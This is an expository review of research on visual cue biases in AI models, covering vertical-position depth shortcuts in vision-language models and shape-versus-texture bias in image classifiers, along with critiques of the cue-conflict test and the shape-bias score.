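Vision-language models take an image and a question and produce a written answer. Many can identify which of two objects is nearer to the camera, and vertical position would often be enough to do so. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions in two existing benchmarks by whether the farther object was higher in the picture. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 80.9% of cases and lower in 10.7%. In the rest, the two objects' heights were too close to classify.

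Every model did worse when the farther object was lower in the image than when it was higher. The accuracy of the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 73.3% to 41.7% on EmbSpatial-Bench, but only from 98.1% to 90.8% on CV-Bench. More training on spatial questions did not reliably help. After training on two million extra examples, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 54.7% to 60.9% on the EmbSpatial questions where the farther object was higher, but dropped from 32.6% to 24.0% on those where it was lower. These questions have four options, so 24% is no better than guessing.

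Photographs in which the farther object is lower may be harder for other reasons. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-drawn scenes inside a square tunnel. Two objects stay at fixed depths while each moves through 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling. The farther object is higher in the picture when both are on the floor and lower when both are on the ceiling, so height no longer indicates depth. For each image, they asked four versions of the question to balance the order of the objects and whether the right answer was yes or no.

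Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when the farther object was higher in the image and 0.36 when it was lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88. Among commercial models, GPT-5.2 got 67.3% and 55.2% right in its default setting, and 98.0% and 92.2% with reasoning switched on. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when the farther object was lower (93.3% against 90.5%). The bias is common but not inevitable, and switching on reasoning roughly halved the gap for GPT-5.2.

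Apparent size also affected some of these models, though it had not affected the driving networks. One variant of the tunnel enlarged the farther object and shrank the nearer one. The score of Molmo-7B trained on the two million spatial examples fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score hardly changed, but it was close to chance throughout, so its stability doesn't show that the model judges distance well.

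### When the model has the depth and answers otherwise

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven open models from five families. Their rendered scenes show two simple objects in a room with a checkerboard floor. The researchers set depth, apparent size and vertical position independently, with 500 scenes per condition. When the cues agree with depth, the nearer object appears larger and lower in the image. In a size conflict, the nearer object appears smaller and both objects are level. In a vertical conflict, the nearer object is higher and both objects have the same apparent size. For real scenes, the researchers picked pairs of objects from SUN RGB-D, a collection of photographs with depth measured by a sensor.

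| Accuracy (%) | Rendered: cues agree | Rendered: size conflict | Rendered: vertical conflict | Photos: cues agree | Photos: vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 52.8 |

LLaVA-OneVision chose the lower object in 92.6% of the rendered vertical conflicts, which is hard to explain unless it relied on vertical position. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it in 57.2%, a nearly even split that could come from a balance between the cue and real depth information or from confusion. The fall from 94.4% also mixes two changes, because a vertical conflict reverses one cue and removes the benefit of the other. The vertical conflict reduced performance more than the size conflict in eight of the eleven models.

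A further experiment makes confusion a less likely explanation. Zou and Marttinen kept the depths fixed and, in steps, either moved an object down the image or enlarged it. The probability that the model called the object nearer rose gradually, much like a psychometric function. The two curves can't be used to rank the cues because vertical position and size have no common scale.

The researchers also counted how often each cue is right in the real photographs. The lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear vertical separation, while the larger object was nearer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in apparent size. A model that weighted cues by reliability would rely more on vertical position, as most of these models do, but this doesn't prove that they do so because the cue is more reliable.

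To find out whether the models that followed the cue lacked information about depth, Zou and Marttinen examined the models' internal representations, which a black-box tester can't do. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for each object's patches, subtracted one object's average from the other's, and trained a linear probe to predict from the difference which object was nearer. They trained it on scenes in which neither size nor vertical position predicted depth, so it couldn't succeed by learning those cues.

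On the rendered vertical conflicts, the readout from Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right depth order in 99.0% of cases, while the model itself answered 42.8% correctly. The readout's accuracy fell to 49% with an image from another scene, so it depended on the picture. It may have relied on a simple cue, because the scenes contain fog that thickens with distance. The fog would still be valid information about depth, and the model's answers mostly did not follow it. This is an example of the general gap between the information a model represents and the information it uses.

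The researchers then strengthened this signal by shifting the two objects' representations in opposite directions along the line that the probe had found. The shift was towards whichever order the readout already indicated, so they did not supply the right answer. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4% on vertical conflicts and from 50.2% to 90.8% on size conflicts. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the two cues lowered its accuracy on vertical conflicts to 36.0%.

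This is good evidence that the depth signal can influence Qwen's answers, but the method doesn't work everywhere. Gemma-4-12B improved by less than four points on the rendered vertical conflicts, and on photographs it got worse even where the cues agreed, from 85.2% to 78.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B also got worse on CV-Bench, from 95.7% to 93.5%.

### A good cue with conditions attached

For objects on flat ground, vertical position in the image gives the exact distance if the camera's height and tilt are known. It stops working for a lamp on a ceiling, a cup on a shelf or a car over the brow of a hill. Relying on vertical position is a shortcut only when a model does so without regard to those conditions.

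People do take some account of the background when they judge distance from vertical position. Van Dijk and de Croon cite a 1966 experiment by William Epstein in which a ceiling-like background reversed the effect, so that objects lower in view looked farther away. But people also judge distance less well when an object floats above the ground, and the objects in Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes can hover at any height. A person might do better than 7.4% on those scenes and still make many mistakes.

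A fairer test changes the condition that makes the cue valid and keeps that change visible in the picture. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) did this by standing objects on pedestals, so that the nearer of two objects could be higher in the picture. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, correctly answered 16, 16 and 15 of the 16 questions where the cue was misleading. Sixteen questions is few, but a model that always picked the lower object would have got all of them wrong.

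The same models did less well on photographs. In 88 of 600 CV-Bench depth questions, the farther object was lower in the frame. Accuracy on these questions was lower than on the rest by 10 points for Opus 5.5, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Gemini. Even so, the models hardly overused the cue, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the right answers and 0.73 to 0.75 with the models' answers. Dan suggests the errors may come from photographs in which it is hard to see whether the two objects stand on the same surface. Those photographs may also be harder in other ways, so the accuracy gaps are an upper limit on the influence of vertical position.

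## Texture against shape in object recognition

A picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant is a total conflict, like the "dax" task, because the name of an object can't fall between two values the way an estimate of distance can. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the test that uses such pictures the de facto standard for studying which visual cues networks prefer, but they criticise its images and score.

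The test came out of a disagreement about how convolutional networks recognise objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes two rival hypotheses. According to the shape hypothesis, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the network recognises a car from its parts. Most researchers assumed something like this, and visualisations of what the later layers respond to often highlighted object parts.

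According to the texture hypothesis, networks recognise objects more by local surface patterns, such as fur, than by overall shape. Networks could still name objects in images with their overall layout destroyed, but they were bad at recognising sketches. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had also built BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that process an image in small patches and can't use how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Local patterns are therefore often enough to name the object, but this doesn't prove that ordinary networks rely on them.

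### A teapot made of golf ball

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, put texture and shape in conflict. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface texture of something else. One was a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another was a camel with zebra stripes. They showed these images to VGG-19, a convolutional network that assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels.

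VGG-19 gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 of the 40 images. The shape label had the higher probability for the other 17, which were 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to give texture less weight for manufactured objects, because a sofa can have any upholstery while a leopard's fur is fairly constant.

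The network usually recognised neither the shape nor the texture, though. Its top-ranked label matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. For the other 31 it was something else, such as "hatchet" for an aeroplane with otter fur. The 23–17 count therefore mostly shows which of two unlikely labels ranked higher.

In a further test, Baker and colleagues took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and rearranged their parts. The network still ranked the right label among its top five guesses for five of the six. People who saw the scrambled silhouettes for a second named only 23% correctly. When the researchers gave the original silhouettes jagged edges, people had no difficulty but the network failed. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks use local pieces of contour but not overall shape. A network could therefore give "shape" answers without recognising shape the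 way people do.

### Building the conflict images

A simpler test is to remove texture altogether. Geirhos and colleagues did this with silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But networks do badly on almost any unfamiliar kind of image, so these failures might have little to do with texture. VGG-19, for example, had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes on white, but for only 7 when the same silhouettes were white on black. The same problem affects *BareBones* (2026), which tests vision-language models on silhouettes and treats the drop in accuracy as evidence of texture bias.

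Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that looked broadly like photographs but contained contradictory cues. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and oven, and 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For a bottle, it was a picture full of bottles, because many identical objects together look like a texture. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks recognised, because a network is unlikely to follow a cue that it can't recognise on its own.

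They then combined the pictures by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network responds to its layout much as it does to the object photograph's, and to its surface patterns much as it does to the texture image's. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, which left 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture.

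Each human trial began with a small square shown for 300 milliseconds. The image followed for 200 milliseconds according to the paper's appendix, or 300 according to its main text. A noise pattern then appeared for 200 milliseconds to limit feedback processing in the brain and make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. The observer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told observers to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which the researchers converted to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

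The project included 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments. Ten of the observers took part in the cue-conflict experiment with neutral instructions, which had 12,800 trials.

### The shape-bias score

The result is usually given as a *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, had shape biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

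The shape bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.3% on the same images, but only 67.3% of its answers matched either cue. So it gave the shape answer on about 15% of images, the texture answer on 52% and some other answer on 33%.

Style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) treats background texture as a confound in the score. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control on 32 more people using silhouettes filled with texture, much like the golf-ball teapot. People still mostly followed shape, and the networks still leaned towards texture, but less strongly. Style transfer therefore doesn't fully explain the difference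 between people and networks, though the size of that difference depends on the images.

People's preference for shape doesn't seem to come from how they understood the question. Ten observers told to report the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%. Children aged four to six make about 88% of their choices by shape, according to data in Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*.

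In *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two macaques to choose between pairs of objects, then showed them images from the Geirhos experiment. On images without a cue conflict, the monkeys were right 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the shape. On images with a conflict, accuracy depended on the pairing of shape and texture. It fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair texture, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Two animals are too few for a general claim about monkeys, but a strong and uniform preference for shape may not be common to all primates.

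### Retraining a network to use shape

To test whether ResNet-50 could use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the object's outline mostly survives, but its surface gives little information about the label. They had used a different style-transfer method for the cue-conflict images, so the network couldn't do well on that test just by learning one method's quirks.

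A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained only on the photographs. A BagNet limited to 9-by-9 pixel patches and trained on stylised images had the right label in its top five for only 10.0% of them, which confirms that local patterns were no longer enough to identify the objects.

The two cases used the same architecture with different training, so convolution doesn't force a network to follow texture in these tests. A deeper network, ResNet-101, had a similar texture bias after training on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, so the bias isn't specific to ImageNet.

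In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) nevertheless argues that the bias comes mainly from the architecture. In a small experiment, networks learned to tell squares with a striped texture from circles with a dotted one, so either cue was enough during training. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed texture. This shows that a network can prefer texture even when both cues are perfectly reliable. The evidence that convolution in particular causes this preference is weaker, because a network with no convolutional layers also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

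Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether training on stylised images made the network more useful. In the table below, the detection score measures how well the network locates objects in Pascal VOC, another set of photographs. The last column gives the ImageNet-C measure, on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Error on corrupted images |
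|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The paper attributes the improvements to greater use of shape. But the network with the 81% shape bias, whose further training used only stylised images, was no better than the ordinary network at detecting objects and had no lower overall error on corrupted images. It coped better with noise but worse with most kinds of blur, and its lower accuracy on clean images puts it at a disadvantage in the last column. It did beat the ordinary network on almost everything except blur in the researchers' own set of distortions. The clearest gains came from training on both datasets, but this also doubled the number of images and added variety, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from using shape.

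Lu and colleagues raised the shape bias without style transfer by imitating how human vision develops from birth to age 25. They trained the network first on blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, then on gradually sharper and more colourful ones. With the strongest version of this schedule, ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 90% on a set of 1.5 million images, compared with 34% after normal training. A milder version gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly higher accuracy than normal training (65.0% against 63.0%). In a smaller comparison, most of the effect came from limiting contrast, which gave a shape bias of 73% on its own, while blur alone gave 41%.

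They also tested networks on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, where the answer can match either the hidden shape or the scenery. Their most shape-biased network identified the shape in 36.2% of images. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images did so in 14.3%, not much above the 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, even though networks trained this way are among the most shape-biased on the Geirhos images. This is consistent with the results on scrambled silhouettes. A network can get a high shape bias by following local contours and still not recognise the overall arrangement.

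### Transformers and vision-language models

Later models generally have a higher shape bias than the networks of 2018, and comparing them helps separate the effects of architecture and training. A *vision transformer* divides an image into patches and lets information pass between any two, however far apart. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and some use a vision transformer while others use a ResNet. The figures below are from Gavrikov and colleagues, who tested vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024.

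| Model | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 45.4% | 63.7% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 59.8% | 83.8% |
| The same CLIP transformer after further training on ImageNet | 32.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% |
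| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% |

Learning from captions did not raise the ResNet's shape bias, so the transformer's higher score can't be due to captions alone. Architecture appears to matter, although the two CLIP models also differ in size. Training matters too, since further training on ImageNet nearly halved the CLIP transformer's score. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of vision models, so the effect of language probably depends on its role in training.

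*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) confirms that models that can generate images also tend to favour shape. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, classifiers built from image generators were the only models then known to match people's shape bias.

These scores may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) still found a difference between human and artificial vision. They made 120,000 new images of three-dimensional objects with substituted textures. People were much better at naming the shapes than any network they tested, though the gap was smaller when shading and shadows were visible.

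### Changing the preference with a prompt

The wording of a question may affect which cue a vision-language model follows. For their main test, Gavrikov and colleagues listed the 16 categories and asked which one best described the image. The average shape bias was 61.6%. When they asked the same models for a short description instead, the average was 63.9%, but fewer answers matched either cue because many descriptions were too vague. GPT-4V was an outlier partly because it refused to answer about 10% of the multiple-choice questions, and the shape bias excludes those refusals.

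A complete system's preference can differ from that of the vision model inside it. The systems' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than that of their own vision models. Gavrikov and colleagues also read the answer probabilities of three open models, which assigned nearly all the probability to one option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. A black-box tester who receives probabilities might therefore learn less from them here than hoped.

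The researchers then asked for "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. Asking for texture usually changed the answers more than asking for shape, probably because the models already leaned towards shape. To look for stronger effects, they had a second language model repeatedly write new prompts based on the scores of earlier ones. The best prompts lowered the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little change in how many answers matched either cue. The search used the same images as the final test, so it is unclear how well these prompts would work on new images.

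A vision-language model's shape-bias score doesn't depend much on the exact wording of the prompt, provided that the prompt doesn't favour either cue. Five slightly different versions of a neutral question gave LLaVA-NeXT 7B a shape bias between 59.2% and 60.2%.

Even the best prompts could not completely reverse the models' preference, just as people told to report texture could not completely reverse theirs. Changing the image had a much larger effect. Adding noise, which damages fine texture, raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 91.7%, and cutting the image into patches and shuffling them lowered it to 6.1%.

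## Preferring a cue, relying on it and being sensitive to it

InternVL-Chat's shape bias ranged from 6% to 92% depending on how Gavrikov and colleagues altered the images, so the score can't describe the model alone. Yet people often go from "texture wins on these images" to "this network recognises objects by texture". That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Each image contains a clean shape cue and a clean texture cue.
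2. The two cues are about equally strong.
3. The answer format favours neither cue.
4. The cue that wins a conflict is also the one the network uses on ordinary photographs.
5. The shape-bias ratio shows how much the network uses each cue.

Researchers have challenged all five. Part of the trouble is that people use the word "bias" for three properties. *Preference* is which cue an observer follows when two cues conflict. *Reliance* is how much performance drops when a tester removes a cue. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer can use a cue when it is present, measured on an absolute scale. A network can score high on one and low on another.

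### Clean cues

The network features that style transfer uses to separate shape from texture may not match what people mean by "shape" and "texture". Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing, category by category, networks' shape and texture answers on the conflict images with the same networks' accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Shape answers tracked accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the conflict images seem to preserve pieces of contour better than overall form. Texture answers also correlated with the shape results, which suggests that some shape information had leaked into the textures.

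Some of this leakage is easy to see, as in the "bottle" texture, which contains many small bottle outlines. Burgert and colleagues add that the textures also include colour, so an answer counted as "texture" may partly reflect colour.

Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some of the observers who kept choosing shape when told to report texture may therefore not have recognised the texture.

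For Geirhos and colleagues, impure cues were the price of images that look broadly like photographs.

### Evenly matched cues

Style transfer spreads texture over the whole picture, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this affects which feature a network prefers. They began with simple drawings made from three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class had two of these features, for example a plus sign and a blue circle. They trained ResNet-18 networks on such classes, then showed the networks images that mixed features from different classes.

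The networks usually preferred the features that covered the most pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking. When the features covered equal numbers of pixels, the networks had no general preference for shape, texture or colour. They also preferred a feature less if its colour varied within a class, if it resembled another class's feature, or if it was missing from some of the training images.

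Wolff and Wolff then took the style-transfer images and an ordinary ResNet-50, and changed only the images.

| Version of the conflict images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, complete shapes only | 72.8% | 66.5% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
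| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Shrinking an object to half its width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter, which may be why the results for the smaller objects favour shape.

The same network therefore prefers texture on one set of images and shape on another. But 66% is not necessarily the true figure. A white background removes texture, but it also makes the outline stand out more than it would in most photographs, and shrinking the objects leaves many of them unrecognised.

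Geirhos and colleagues' control experiment with texture-filled silhouettes provides contrary evidence, since networks still leaned towards texture without a textured background. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette loses the contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps. Geirhos and colleagues found the silhouette results much harder to interpret, because filled silhouettes don't separate shape and texture as clearly.

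Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background texture to white in steps and replaced object naming with a version of the "dax" task. A network processed three images: a reference image, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They compared the numbers the network produced for each image just before its output layer, and counted the match whose numbers were closer to the reference's as the network's choice. Every trial therefore produced a shape or texture choice, unlike in the usual test.

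An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials with the full background, but in slightly more than half with a white background. The vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials with the white background. Tartaglini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the background test with the original naming procedure, so the new task doesn't explain the change.

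An untrained network also chose shape often, which exposed a weakness in their method. This was probably because images with matching shapes had the object in exactly the same place. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture. The preference was weaker for unfamiliar shapes and textures, the closest equivalent of the children's task, and some networks preferred texture when those unfamiliar shapes were large. The method requires the model's internal numbers, so testers can't use it on a model that returns only answers.

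Wolff and Wolff compare the strength of the cues by counting pixels, but there is no natural unit for comparing a long outline with a large patch of fur. A tester can avoid choosing a unit by varying the strength of a cue and reporting how the preference changes, as both groups did with the background.

### The answer format

In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both suspect that these icons encouraged shape answers, especially from people who saw both cues and weren't sure which to report. The suspicion is reasonable, but neither group tested it by repeating the conflict experiment with written labels instead of icons.

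Limiting the labels a network can choose from can give it credit for an answer that wasn't its first choice. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose top three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer, the tester records "cat", and the network gets credit for recognising a cat. Across a range of convolutional networks, limiting the labels raised the share of shape answers from 4% to 20% and the share of texture answers from 21% to 30%.

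People also had only 16 options, so limiting the networks' options makes the comparison fairer in one respect. The restriction doesn't always change shape bias much. ResNet-50's was 18% or 19% with all 1,000 labels and 22% with the restricted set. For this network, the larger danger is overestimating how often it recognises anything in these images.

### Taking a cue away

A network could follow texture in every style-transfer image and still name ordinary photographs by outline, just as a bird classifier can follow the background whenever it conflicts with the bird and hardly need it otherwise. Jiang and colleagues point out that a texture answer doesn't show that the network lacks shape information.

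Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time:

- **Global shape.** They cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide, big enough to show a whole wheel or head.
- **Local shape.** They did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. This breaks up the parts as well.
- **Texture.** They used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths surfaces and mostly leaves strong edges alone.
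- **Colour.** They converted the image to greyscale.

To check that each change affected the intended cue, the researchers measured 800 images before and after. Two measures assessed fine detail, using brightness variation within small windows and the share of the image's energy in high frequencies. Two others assessed how well edges were preserved. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the bilateral filter reduced the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. Gaussian blur removed more texture (0.35) but also more shape (0.66). Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid reduced the shape score to 0.18 and left the texture score at 1.00.

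Twenty people then saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from an alphabetical list of 16 object categories, or "not clear" if they couldn't recognise the image. Each person saw only one version of each image, so nobody could learn the answer from an easier version. The networks classified the same images. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
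|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. EfficientNet shows that better training isn't always enough. The CLIP model's results were closest to those of people.

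For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, removing local shape did more damage than removing texture, but this pattern depends on the kind of picture. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, which makes sense for fields and residential areas, and those trained on medical images tended to rely more on colour.

The table makes the comparison between cues look stronger than it is. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 may have kept 80% of its accuracy under the filter and 28% under the shuffle partly because the shuffle removed more of the cue it targeted. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes reduce cues without eliminating them. Comparing observers under the same change is safer. People and ResNet-50 saw identical shuffled images, and people did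 far better.

Shuffling also creates artificial seams between the pieces, so the researchers drew the seams onto unshuffled images as a control. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with shuffling. With a 4-by-4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%, respectively. The seams therefore account for some of the loss, and for much of it when the pieces are small.

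The scoring was also stricter for networks, which had to give the right category a probability above 50%. When the researchers accepted the network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 scored 36% without local shape, still less than half of what people scored.

These findings are consistent with the cue-conflict result. ResNet-50 can follow texture when shape and texture conflict and still name most smoothed photographs correctly, because the two cues usually agree in photographs and either may be enough to identify the object.

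### Textured squares and circles

Kayyam rejects the conclusion that these networks don't have a texture bias. If suppression leaves part of a cue behind, a network may keep using what remains, and the tester will underestimate its reliance. For example, a leopard in a smoothed image still has spots. Kayyam instead makes images simple enough to separate the two cues, using the striped squares and dotted circles mentioned earlier. The texture stays inside the object, which removes the background problem, and the objects vary in size and position so that a network can't use location as a cue.

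The networks scored almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. They favored texture when the two cues conflicted, and they scored higher with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests led to the same conclusion in this experiment.

But the experiment is very small, with two classes, images of 28 by 28 pixels, and networks that each trained on 5,000 images for ten passes. To isolate the effect of architecture, Kayyam left out the training techniques that made such a difference to ResNet-50. In the texture-only test, texture also filled the whole image to avoid revealing an outline, so it covered far more pixels than it had in training. Critics found the same kind of imbalance in the style-transfer images.

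Kayyam also tried a convolutional network in which few units are active at once. It used shape more on the squares and circles, but the improvement didn't carry over to textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing. Results from such small networks are weak evidence about large ones with modern training.

Part of the disagreement is about words. In the abstract of *Position*, Kayyam argues that researchers often mistake sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. The results from Burgert and colleagues fit that description fairly well, since the basic ResNet-50 lost much more from the fine shuffle than from the coarse one. Both sides think such networks depend on small pieces of the image, but they disagree about whether those pieces count as shape and whether better training can fix the problem.

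### Why an easy cue can beat an equally good one

In Kayyam's training images, shape and texture were equally reliable, so reliability can't explain the preference for texture. The explanation may be that texture is easier to extract, a property that Hermann and colleagues call availability and distinguish from predictivity.

They built artificial data from two hidden numbers, one for each cue. A cue's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the class. To make a cue more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input, which leaves its predictivity unchanged. They then compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier:

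shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here "reliance" means how closely the decisions follow the shortcut cue minus how closely they follow the better cue, a different measure from the drop in accuracy used above. The subtraction is necessary because even an optimal classifier may use a weaker cue to some extent.

When both cues were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. They favoured it even when it was less predictive, if the difference in availability was large enough. This bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

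The researchers derived a similar result mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let *a* be the scale of a cue and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. In their approximation, a network with ReLU units (which turn negative values into zero) is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

*a*₁μ₁ > *a*₂μ₂

If the cues are equally predictive, the larger one wins. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive cue would win once its scale was about 1.24 times that of the other. This figure is only an illustration, because real networks are much more complicated.

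The same effect appears with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the gap in performance between images where bird and background agreed and images where they conflicted grew much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved the networks' performance on conflicting images.

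Texture may have the same advantage as a background, since it covers a large area while an outline is thin. This also limits the comparison with human perception. People in Ernst and Banks's experiment gave more weight to the more precise sense, but a network may prefer texture because it was easier to learn, so its preference doesn't show which cue is more reliable.

### Ratios and absolute scores

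A network that gives the shape answer on 8% of conflict images and the texture answer on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gives them on 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues use this example to show that the ratio doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network's shape bias can also rise because the network has become worse at using texture.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberries. They turned images of the first group into white contours on black and images of the second into rearranged patches from inside the object. Each category has 300 images. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with agreement scores of 0.98 and 0.80.

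The new score uses a network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label has rank *r*ᵢ on image *i*, then over *N* images

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

Suppose the correct label ranks first on one image, second on another and hundredth on a third. The sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would count the answers for the second and third images as equally wrong.

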